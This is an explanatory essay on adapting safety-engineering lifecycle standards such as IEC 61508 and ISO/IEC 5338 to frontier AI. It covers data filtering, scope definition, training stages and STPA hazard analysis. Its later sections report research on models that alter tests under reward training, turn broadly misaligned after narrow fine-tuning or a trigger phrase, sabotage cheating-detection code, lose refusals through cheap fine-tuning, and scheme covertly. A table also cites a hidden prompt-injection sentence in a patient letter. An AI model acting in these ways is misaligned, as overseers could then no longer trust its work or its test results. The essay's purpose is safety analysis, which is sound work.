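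The team also applies any guard rails it has defined. A guard rail can limit the model's output or switch to a safer model when something looks wrong. For example, if oil on the lens made the images unlike anything in the training data, the system could stop the press.

That would work much like a safety function in IEC 61508, because it brings the press to a safe state. But ISO/IEC 5338 doesn't require guard rails, and the company decides how often to validate.

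If a system retrains itself without human involvement, the company should make it roll back automatically to an earlier version when results cross a set threshold. This protects users well against a bad update. The standard also suggests rollback when incoming data has changed, but that helps only if the earlier version performs better on the new data. For example, last month's spam filter probably won't perform better after spammers change their wording.

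Frontier developers can also monitor a released version and roll back to the previous one, but checking for data drift is less useful to them. If a model was trained on much of the public web, few requests will differ much from its training data, and those that do may be harmless. A request for help with a cyberattack can look like an ordinary programming question.

### Two further sources on data

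ISO/IEC 8183, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data life cycle framework* (2023), covers data throughout an AI system's life. It defines ten stages: idea conception, business requirements, data planning, data acquisition, data preparation, building a model, system deployment, system operation, data decommissioning and system decommissioning.

An earlier version, ISO/IEC's draft *Data life cycle framework* (2022), describes data planning as deciding what data the project needs, how much, and where to get it. The team can also plan to create synthetic (artificial) data to supplement what is available. Giving this work its own stage is useful because the team has to think about its data before collecting it.

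The draft also explains why data and systems have separate decommissioning stages. The factory might scrap the camera but keep its images to train a replacement, or delete the images while the camera is still in use.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality. Ullrich and colleagues list Part 2 as data quality measures and Part 4 as a data quality process framework. ISO/IEC 5338 mentions the series only as additional information, so a company can conform to ISO/IEC 5338 without using the series.

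Quality measures would help the camera's developer set a limit on labelling errors, such as at most 1% of labels. A safety engineer would also want to know which labels were wrong, because if they were all on images of black gloves, the dataset could meet its target and still produce a dangerous camera.

### What IEC 61508 already had

Safety engineers have long known that wrong data can make a correct program dangerous. For example, before using a laser scanner to protect people from a robot, an engineer has to set its range, resolution and protective zones. If the engineer enters 20 centimetres instead of 2 metres, the scanner will work as designed but stop the robot too late.

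IEC 61508 defines software to include data, as the chip company Analog Devices points out in a blog post, so settings like these are part of the software. Annex G in Part 3 gives guidance on adapting lifecycles to "data driven systems", whose behaviour depends on such data. The Italian edition, CEI (2011), marks this annex as informative, meaning it contains advice but no requirements.

The annex is a reasonable starting point for machine learning, since a trained model's weights are also data that determine behaviour. But nobody chose a neural network's weights individually, and an engineer cannot check each one the way they can check the scanner's settings against a drawing of the factory. The developer has to control the data that produced the weights, and ISO/IEC 5338 adds that control.

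The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) thinks the gap extends beyond IEC 61508. It says safety standards focus on systems, hardware and software, and cover data poorly or not at all, with aviation a notable exception.

### Does the data process fit pretraining?

The data process in ISO/IEC 5338 assumes that a team knows the model's task, can collect inputs paired with the correct outputs, and can make the data resemble what the system will receive in use. A web-scale pretraining corpus meets these assumptions only technically.

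The task in pretraining is usually to predict the next fragment of text, but few users want a model for that. According to the draft of ISO/IEC 8183, the idea for a system should be turned into one or more questions that the system can answer, but a frontier developer couldn't list all the questions its model can answer.

The corpus also contains input-output pairs, since the next fragment of a web page can serve as the right output for the text before it. A program can create billions of these pairs without anyone labelling them, so the standard's advice on choosing and training labellers does not apply to them. But each pair records only what somebody wrote, which may be false, useless or harmful.

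Web pages don't closely resemble the requests that people send to a chatbot, and the developer deliberately includes far more subjects in the corpus than any one application needs. The developer also can't check whether the data represents uses that don't exist yet.

Parts of the process still work well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes removing duplicate text so that the model memorises less, and filtering out sexual content and personal information. These choices fit the standard's reasons for filtering quite closely. The report mentions filters tailored to individual harms only as future work.

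The data used after pretraining fits less well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks. The developer can inspect the tasks and the scoring program in advance, but not the attempts. If the scoring program checks only whether code passes its tests, the model may learn to change the tests.

The closest example in ISO/IEC 5338 to training a model against a scoring program is recording an orchestrated process, such as actors performing scenes for a video dataset. That example lacks one risk of such training, which is that the model can get better at exploiting the scoring program as training continues.

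Synthetic text complicates lineage because it comes from another model, so a full record would also have to include that model's training data. The closest advice in the data process of ISO/IEC 5338 is about augmentation, such as rotating images. Ullrich and colleagues list a planned ISO/IEC technical report on synthetic data, TR 42103, which may help.

Feedback from models is also hard to place in the lifecycle models. Beam's developer trained two "teacher" models, one for general capabilities and one for safety, and used both to train the final model. Because the final model learned from the teachers' judgements of its outputs, a flaw in the safety teacher could affect it without appearing in any dataset that people had collected and checked.

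ISO/IEC 5338 recommends validating the tools that support labelling. A developer could sensibly extend this advice to scoring programs and teacher models, although it was probably written for simpler tools.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Some pretraining data is dangerous because it is accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at helping with harmful biology. According to the report, filtering effectively prevents some unwanted capabilities, but filtering large datasets is expensive and error-prone, and can lower data quality.

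*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (short fragments of text). One model received unfiltered data and the others filtered versions.

To build the filter, the researchers used an existing language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible harmful uses. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. The strong version removed every flagged document.

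A weaker version did the same in the main part but was more selective in the final 50 billion tokens. There, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The team measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. They had to choose these questions carefully, because picking the longest answer in the original multiple-choice test scored 46%. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

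They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid some of those later safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

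A second study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), found that hiding only the unwanted tokens in a document works better than deleting the whole document. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out medical content as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed only about one thirtieth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and less than one seven-thousandth to match the token-filtered model. Both filtering methods became more effective as the models grew. The models with hidden tokens also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model, which weakens the objection that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse it.

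How much safety this gives depends partly on what an attacker already has. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the extra computing is cheap, but expect obtaining good training data to be the main obstacle. They point out that the datasets and tests for their experiment cost more than $200,000 to create.

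This argument is convincing only where the data is hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues also removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Performance fell on viral proteins and almost nowhere else. But fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored its performance for about $80 of computing, so an attacker who already had those sequences would have to spend little more.

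Developers may be able to make this kind of attack harder. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring the lost ability then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Filtering also has limits that don't depend on fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it, so a filtered model with web search could still help with a dangerous task. Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up without learning any particular fact. All the evidence on language models comes from models much smaller than frontier models.

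Even so, these experiments show that preparing data can be a safety measure. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first among ways to reduce risk. Filtering is closest to that, while classifiers that block dangerous answers are more like guards, which rank lower. A lifecycle for frontier models should therefore include a safety decision before pretraining, with a record of what the developer removed and how well the filter worked. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that developers who mentioned such filtering hadn't published precise details of either.

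The order of work would also have to be closer to that of IEC 61508, because someone has to decide which knowledge is dangerous before the filter can remove it. If the developer discovers another dangerous subject after pretraining, it can still add a classifier, but it would have to pretrain the model again to filter that subject out of the training data.

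## How can the scope be defined for a model with no intended purpose?

A developer needs some idea of who will use a model, and for what, before it can decide which knowledge is too dangerous to train on. Under IEC 61508, engineers address such questions in the first two phases, concept and overall scope definition, by specifying the equipment, its boundary, its environment and the hazards that the analysis will cover. A frontier developer can't do this in the usual way, because a general-purpose model has no single use.

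### What the first two phases fix

Fowler's example of a busy road shows how much depends on these choices. The traffic is the equipment, and the pedestrians are part of its environment. Engineers would record the width of the road, the speed limit, typical weather, nearby schools, and how many pedestrians are children or have a disability. They might then limit the analysis to one crossing area and leave out collisions between vehicles.

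The environment affects how much protection pedestrians need. On a quiet road, their own care may be enough, but according to Fowler it becomes much less effective as traffic grows. If a school opens next to the road, a crossing that used to be safe enough may no longer be, even though nobody has changed it.

A mistake in the first two phases carries through to the SIL and the final validation. If the engineers forget cyclists when they describe the traffic, they will probably never write a requirement about them.

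The AI documents also begin with a purpose. The technical processes in ISO/IEC 5338 start with business or mission analysis, followed by stakeholder needs and requirements. The OECD starts with "plan and design", and in NIST's Map function a company establishes the context in which people will use the system. These starting points are looser than a hazard analysis needs. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO/IEC 5338, requirements can keep changing while people use the system, as unforeseen situations arise. This flexibility suits a frontier developer, but somebody still has to write a first version of the requirements. That is harder for a frontier model, whose stakeholders include almost everyone, than for an office spam filter, whose developer can ask the office staff.

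### Purpose in the EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines the intended purpose of an AI system as the use that the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Lawyers can look for the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

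Other definitions depend on that of "intended purpose". A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. Such a model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. Read literally, the model on its own has no intended purpose, so it also has no performance and no foreseeable misuse in the Act's sense. It acquires a purpose only when someone builds a system around it. Even then the purpose may be unclear, because the Act also recognises general-purpose AI *systems*, which can serve a variety of purposes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the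 purpose and risk class of such systems can be harder to discern.

The Act deals with the risks of the model itself separately. It defines "systemic risk" by a model's high-impact capabilities and their effects on society, without reference to a purpose. If a developer builds its own model into its product, the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems, according to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

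### The argument for an operating domain

Self-driving cars have an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which the car is designed to work properly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that other AI systems need one too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety means preventing a system from harming people and its surroundings. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm.
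2. The causes and consequences of a harm differ between applications, even when the same risk appears in many of them.
3. An assessor therefore has to know the conditions of use to identify the hazards and judge how likely and how severe they are.
4. General-purpose models have no defined conditions of use, and they have too many possible applications for anyone to assess them all.
5. Nobody can therefore assess the safety of such a model in general, and each intended use needs its own risk assessment.

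The first premise is ordinary safety engineering. An invented reference illustrates the second, since it is a nuisance in a school essay but could be serious in a court filing. The third is also widely accepted. Khlaaf points out that a driving system that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, hold that every safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) should describe where the system will operate and under what constraints.

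The fourth premise is weaker, because an assessor could group the applications. Khlaaf's own scheme has 17 application areas, including conservation, law and defence, and also covers users, assets and the parts of a system through which harm can arise. But an area such as "human health" includes both appointment reminders and drug dosing, so grouping doesn't help much.

A stronger objection is that the second premise doesn't apply equally to every harm. If a model can give someone working instructions for a biological weapon, it matters little whether the request came through a tutoring app or a coding tool. Access and safeguards still affect the probability of harm, but an assessor can learn much about this hazard by testing the model alone. Khlaaf's conclusion therefore seems right for a claim that a model is "safe", but too strong if it means that nobody can assess any of the model's dangers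 before choosing an application.

Khlaaf also compares AI with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. However, they certify engines separately from aircraft, so a component meant for several products can be assessed on its own, as long as someone states the conditions it has to work in.

A developer who can't state a purpose has several other ways to limit the analysis:

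| Basis for the scope | What takes the place of the equipment and its environment | Hazards in view | Earliest useful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A described attack or accident involving the model | The harms in the scenario | Before pretraining |
| Deployed product | The product and the people around it | All hazards of that product | When someone designs the product |
| Usage policy | The uses that the developer permits | Hazards of the permitted uses | Before release |
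| Component with assumed uses | The model and a stated set of conditions | Hazards under those conditions | After the developer has tested the model |

### Scope by threat scenario

A developer can start with a few areas of severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describe scenarios in which a model might contribute to each. Companies' frontier safety frameworks broadly take this approach. Each scenario specifies who acts, what the model does and what harm follows, so an analyst has something definite to study.

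Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, combined such a scenario with a method from safety engineering. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for inadequate control as well as broken parts, and it has four steps:

1. Define the losses that people want to prevent, and the hazards, which in STPA are system states that can lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
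3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, if someone gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon.
4. Work out how each of these could happen.

For the factory press with a camera, one command is "stop the press". The model might not give this command because it doesn't recognise a glove, or the command could end while a hand is still inside the press.

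Mylius used an existing scenario in which an AI agent sends secret code out of the company that developed it. Mylius defined the system as the whole company, including its staff and monitoring software, and placed the public internet outside the boundary. The analysis covered only the period when the agent is in use.

The STPA analysis found organisational and human causes as well as technical ones, and Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods might miss. The evidence is limited because the analysis was compared with a safety case sketch that was never meant to be complete. Still, the company frameworks that Mylius examined mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

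The effort STPA requires may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of online services. They found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents.

The main weakness is that the threat scenario sets the scope. Analysts using STPA can search thoroughly inside the scenario, but they can't find a hazard that belongs to a scenario nobody wrote. Mylius accepts this limit when threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, and would concentrate on preventing those before trying to cover everything. That priority is sensible for catastrophic harm, but it reverses the order in IEC 61508, where engineers identify the hazards first and then judge how much each one matters.

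### Scope by deployed product

Once a model is part of a product, engineers can describe almost everything that the first two phases of IEC 61508 require. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent that a frontier developer uses internally. The developer is a generic company modelled from public documents. In the paper's control structure, a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent all act directly or indirectly on the company's codebase, which has much the same role as the equipment under control in IEC 61508.

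The team considered HAZOP, a method the chemical industry uses to study what happens when a process deviates from its design. They rejected it because it assumes that each part of a process has a clear design intent, and lacking a design intent is a similar problem to lacking an intended purpose. They used STPA and two related methods instead.

The first of these, STECA, is a way to find gaps in an early description of who controls what. The published material described four control actions, including pausing or restricting the system, without identifying who performs them. It identified someone who could expand the agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The company might have assigned these roles internally, but an outsider couldn't check.

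With STPA, the team found that a command to stop the agent could come too late because a warning was waiting in a queue or the approval procedure was slow. The other method, FRAM, examines how normal variation in people's work can combine to create a hazard. For example, the company might upgrade the agent's model overnight while the monitoring software is still set up for the old one. Or a reviewer might read the agent's explanation before its code, then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

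A test of the model alone would find none of these problems. But Carlucci and colleagues did not have operational data, so they could not confirm the problems occur in practice and did not rank them by severity. They also expect that different analysts would find different hazards. FRAM needed adjusting because it assumes technology behaves more consistently than an AI agent does. It also does not cover an agent that deliberately tries to avoid the controls.

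Two other studies also depend on having a particular product. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried their STPA-based framework on a system that an intelligence agency might use to monitor chats. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a software tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards it found include a model call that nobody logs and a report that goes out by email before anyone corrects its errors. These hazards come from the tool around the model, so replacing the model wouldn't remove them.

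Product analysis is therefore the closest substitute for an ordinary IEC 61508 scope, but it comes late. Barrett and colleagues considered only the operating phase, and their framework doesn't address whether a developer should train or deploy a more capable system. It also takes a lot of work. The developer can analyse its own chatbot and coding agent, but its customers may have built thousands of other products, and results for one may be of little use in analysing the next.

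### Scope by usage policy

A developer can instead try to narrow the model's uses. The developer's usage policy might ban medical diagnosis or screening job applicants, and the developer could then leave those uses out of its analysis.

The AI Act gives such limits some legal effect. It places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and the classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose. On 19 May 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on how to make this classification, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

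The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in effect give a system a very broad intended purpose if its provider doesn't choose one. Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026) quotes the relevant passage, which says that if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives general-purpose systems as an example of systems without such a clear limit.

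The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the draft may demand a lot of providers, who would have to describe their limits clearly, concretely and coherently "across all materials". A ban on medical use would presumably have little effect if the same company advertised its chatbot to hospitals.

Even a clear ban on a use mainly changes who is responsible for it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, and an employee of another company does it anyway. That employee's company may have changed the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The job applicants face the same risk of unfair rejection as if there were no ban.

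A safety engineer would have to include this case in the analysis, because IEC 61508 covers foreseeable misuse and malicious acts. The engineer could count the ban as risk reduction only to the extent that the developer enforces it, for example by detecting forbidden requests, and has measured how often the enforcement works.

A ban can even leave the new provider with less information. Under the July 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 25*, when somebody turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that the system should not be changed in this way. This is a reasonable liability rule, since a company shouldn't have to assist with a use it has forbidden, but it is unhelpful for safety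 because the people taking the greatest risk could know the least about the model.

### A component with assumed uses

Makers of sensors and computer chips also sell to customers whose products they may never see. Under IEC 61508, a supplier can offer a "compliant item", a component that it claims meets the relevant parts of the standard, with a safety manual that explains what the component does, how it can fail and how customers must use it. The car standard ISO 26262 has the "safety element out of context", which a supplier designs for assumed safety requirements and surroundings rather than for a particular vehicle. The carmaker later checks whether those assumptions are true of its vehicle. If they aren't, either the component or the vehicle has to change.

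A pressure sensor's manual might give the pressure range, the permitted temperatures and how often to test the sensor. The supplier can claim that the sensor is suitable for a safety function at a certain SIL if the customer follows the manual, but not that the sensor has a SIL of its own.

A frontier developer could write a similar manual for a model it sells through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Suppose a software company uses the API to build a hospital tool that reads letters from family doctors and marks the urgent ones. The hazard is that an urgent letter waits in the routine pile while the patient gets worse.

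| Assumption in the developer's manual | Duty passed to the software company or hospital | How it could break |
|---|---|---|
| The letters are typed and in English | Send all other letters straight to a nurse | A scanner turns handwriting into plausible but wrong text |
| A nurse reads every letter within two days | Provide enough staff and check that it happens | After a year of good results, the nurses only skim the routine pile |
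| The tool uses the version that the developer tested | Repeat the tests before changing versions | The developer withdraws that version |
| Nobody has fine-tuned the model | Reassess the model after any further training | The software company fine-tunes it on old letters |
| The letters contain no instructions aimed at the model | Screen the letters for such instructions | A patient adds a hidden sentence asking for the letter to be marked urgent |

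The manual is useful because it makes the dependencies explicit. Suppose the hospital receives 1,040 urgent letters a year (20 a week) and can tolerate one late one a year. If the model misses 2% of them, about 21 a year end up in the routine pile, and the nurses must catch 20 of those. If a new version misses 4%, equally careful nurses will let about two through. The new version might score better on most other tasks, so the hospital would have to repeat its own test to measure how many urgent letters it misses.

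The AI Act already contains part of this arrangement. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are generally exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement would give the software company much of the content of a safety manual, but the article does not require the developer to list its assumptions in a form the hospital can check.

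The arrangement works less well when the developer has to describe the component. A pressure sensor has one function, and its maker knows most of the ways it can fail. The API developer sells the same model for thousands of uses, and the model's mistakes depend partly on how each customer words its instructions. The developer could write detailed manuals for a few common uses, such as sorting documents, but a single manual for all uses would probably contain assumptions like "a qualified person reviews important outputs", which are too vague to check. The software company would then have to do most of the testing, even though it can't see the training data and may know little about why the model fails.

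A safety manual is written for customers who want a safe product, and a customer who buys API access to prepare a cyberattack will ignore it. The developer therefore can't pass that hazard to the customer and has to analyse it before release, using threat scenarios.

Frontier developers therefore probably need to define the scope more than once. Before pretraining, they can use threat scenarios to set limits on severe misuse. After testing the model, they can state the conditions under which it suits particular kinds of product, and whoever builds the product can then do a full hazard analysis. Developers need to be able to revise the first scope, since they may discover during training that the model has a dangerous skill the original scenarios didn't include.

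## Should pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning be separate stages?

A developer can revise its scope during training only if it stops to examine the model. None of the four AI lifecycle models has a stopping point between the start of training and the final tests, because each treats model-building as a single step. For a frontier model, that step can take months and involve several kinds of training.

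### One step called "build"

In ISO/IEC 5338, model-building belongs to the implementation process, which turns requirements and a design into a working part of the system. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, a team making a machine learning model carries out three activities:

1. **Algorithm selection:** choosing a learning method that suits the task, such as sorting items into classes or predicting a time series.
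2. **Model training:** running the algorithm repeatedly over the training data to set the model's weights.
3. **Model tuning:** finding the hyperparameters that give the best results on validation data.

Hyperparameters are settings for training, such as how much each step may change the weights. "Tuning" in this standard is therefore different from fine-tuning, though readers could easily confuse the two when they see "(re)train and tune model" listed as a key step.

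Fine-tuning is closer to what the standard calls transfer learning, which it covers in one short paragraph. To save effort, a team trains an existing model further for "a slightly different use case". That description fits a spam filter retrained for a second company, but it fits post-training poorly, because post-training turns a program that continues text into an assistant. The paragraph also includes no advice on checking how the extra training affected the model's other behaviour.

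The process's two AI-specific outcomes are a working model and documentation of how the team made it. A frontier developer could produce both once, at the end.

The other documents are no more detailed. iTeh Standards' preview of ISO/IEC 22989 lists transfer learning and retraining among the machine learning concepts, but the lifecycle has a single "design and development" stage. The OECD puts building a model and adapting an existing one in the same phase. NIST's stage is "build and use model", which its companion chart describes as creating or selecting algorithms and training models.

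Standards for testing follow the same pattern. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) maps testing processes to the verification and validation stage in ISO/IEC 22989. A test team that followed this mapping would normally start after the model was finished.

### The generative AI amendments

ISO and IEC have drafted amendments on generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053. ISO/IEC 23053 describes how machine learning systems work, and DIN's contents list shows that its pipeline has a single "modelling" step before verification and validation. Neither amendment seems likely to split the build stage.

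The draft for ISO/IEC 22989, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. It adds that developers typically build one by supervised or self-supervised learning on a large amount of data. In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data itself, as in next-word prediction. The definition describes pretraining fairly well but doesn't cover the training that comes afterwards.

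Fine-tuning appears in a passage on retrieval, a way to give a model new information without retraining it. The passage refers to a new subclause, 5.24, which may explain fine-tuning further. But clause 5 covers concepts, and the lifecycle stages are in clause 6. The only change DIN's abstract mentions is the addition of terms relating to generative AI. Fine-tuning will therefore probably become a better-defined concept without becoming a stage.

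The amendment to the other standard, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), has even less room to describe a new pipeline. A German catalogue lists the draft at two pages.

Voting on both drafts closed on 17 November 2025, and the European catalogue lists their publication date as 17 March 2027. In October 2025 ISO/IEC also registered a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, followed a day later by one to ISO/IEC 23053. The catalogue entries for these amendments don't give a subject, so they could still deal with the lifecycle.

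### What happens inside the build stage

Companies that sell access to their models publish little about how they train them, so the best descriptions come from developers that release their weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, is one of the clearest. Its models are no longer among the most capable, but the report covers every kind of training relevant to this section.

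Alibaba pretrained the models on about 36 trillion tokens in three parts. The first used more than 30 trillion tokens of general text. The second used about 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code and reasoning. The third used long documents, so that the models could handle up to 32,768 tokens at once instead of 4,096. Many developers would call the last two parts "mid-training", but Alibaba counts them as pretraining.

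Post-training of the largest models had four stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to hard problems. The second was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check. In this stage, 170 training steps raised the largest model's score on a mathematics contest from 70.1 to 85.1. The third stage was another round of supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to answer either with or without long reasoning. The fourth was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

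The last two steps made the 32-billion-parameter model better at following instructions but slightly worse at the same mathematics contest. Although the skill is harmless, the drop shows that a test result from the middle of post-training may no longer be true at the end.

Alibaba trained its smaller models to imitate the larger ones, a method called distillation, instead of putting them through all four steps. Distillation took about a tenth of the computing time.

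| Step | Starting point | Training material | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random weights | Trillions of tokens of text, code and other data | The original developer |
| Mid-training | A pretrained model | A smaller, more selective set of data | The original developer |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A pretrained model | Examples of good answers | The developer, often with paid experts or other models writing examples |
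| Reinforcement learning | A model that can already attempt the tasks | Tasks and a scoring method | The developer, sometimes with tasks from suppliers |
| Distillation | Usually a smaller model | Outputs of a stronger model | The same developer or another company |
| Later fine-tuning | A finished model | A customer's own data | The customer, or anyone who has the weights |

Throughout these steps, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a particular moment. A checkpoint lets them resume training after a hardware fault, return to an earlier version or start several new models from the same point.

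The order in the table is not fixed. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a checkpoint of its previous version and trained it on roughly another 950 billion tokens. Development then branched instead of following a single sequence, as DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming. It trained one general model on the specialists' outputs and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

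Different companies can also carry out different steps. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its model R1 along with six smaller reasoning models, which it had made by fine-tuning models that Alibaba and Meta had pretrained. This fine-tuning, a form of distillation, used about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped to produce. Anyone who downloaded the smaller models could train them again.

Post-training has become harder to treat as a minor final step because it has grown. In 2024, DeepSeek reported that post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours used for its V3 model, or roughly 0.2%. For V3.2 a year later, the post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining budget.

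### Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke et al., 2025) is the best-known evidence that a training step can change more than the skills it was meant to change. If each step changed only those skills, separating the stages would be mostly record-keeping.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming examples. In each, a user asked for coding help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

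The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. Some recommended harmful actions, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that harmful behaviour extended far beyond the narrow task in the training data.

A second model, used as a control, learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. That model showed no broad misalignment, so the code alone can't fully explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind the answers seems to matter. Someone who scanned the two datasets only for security flaws would have found no difference between them.

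In another version of the experiment, the insecure code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise. A customer who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

These results have limits. The researchers chose the eight questions partly because they drew striking answers, and the rate was much lower on a broader set of questions. Another language model judged the answers. The effect was also weaker in some other models. Few customers have thousands of examples in which an assistant secretly harms its user.

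Later experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to code or to GPT-4o. Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned smaller open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion parameters was affected. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found similarly broad misalignment after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. It also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, though a developer must notice the problem before using this remedy.

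*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) reports the experiment closest to real frontier training. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

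The team then applied ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. A developer who ran only one round of tests, at the end and mostly in chat, could have missed a fault that was visible earlier. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12% is not an estimate for released models.

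Customers' fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards in a simpler way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened this tendency, though less. The hospital's software supplier in the previous section could weaken a model's safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes the model on old letters.

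### Evaluation awareness

Training can also change how much the tests reveal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025), the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They looked for these actions in many artificial situations and read the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised it was being tested.

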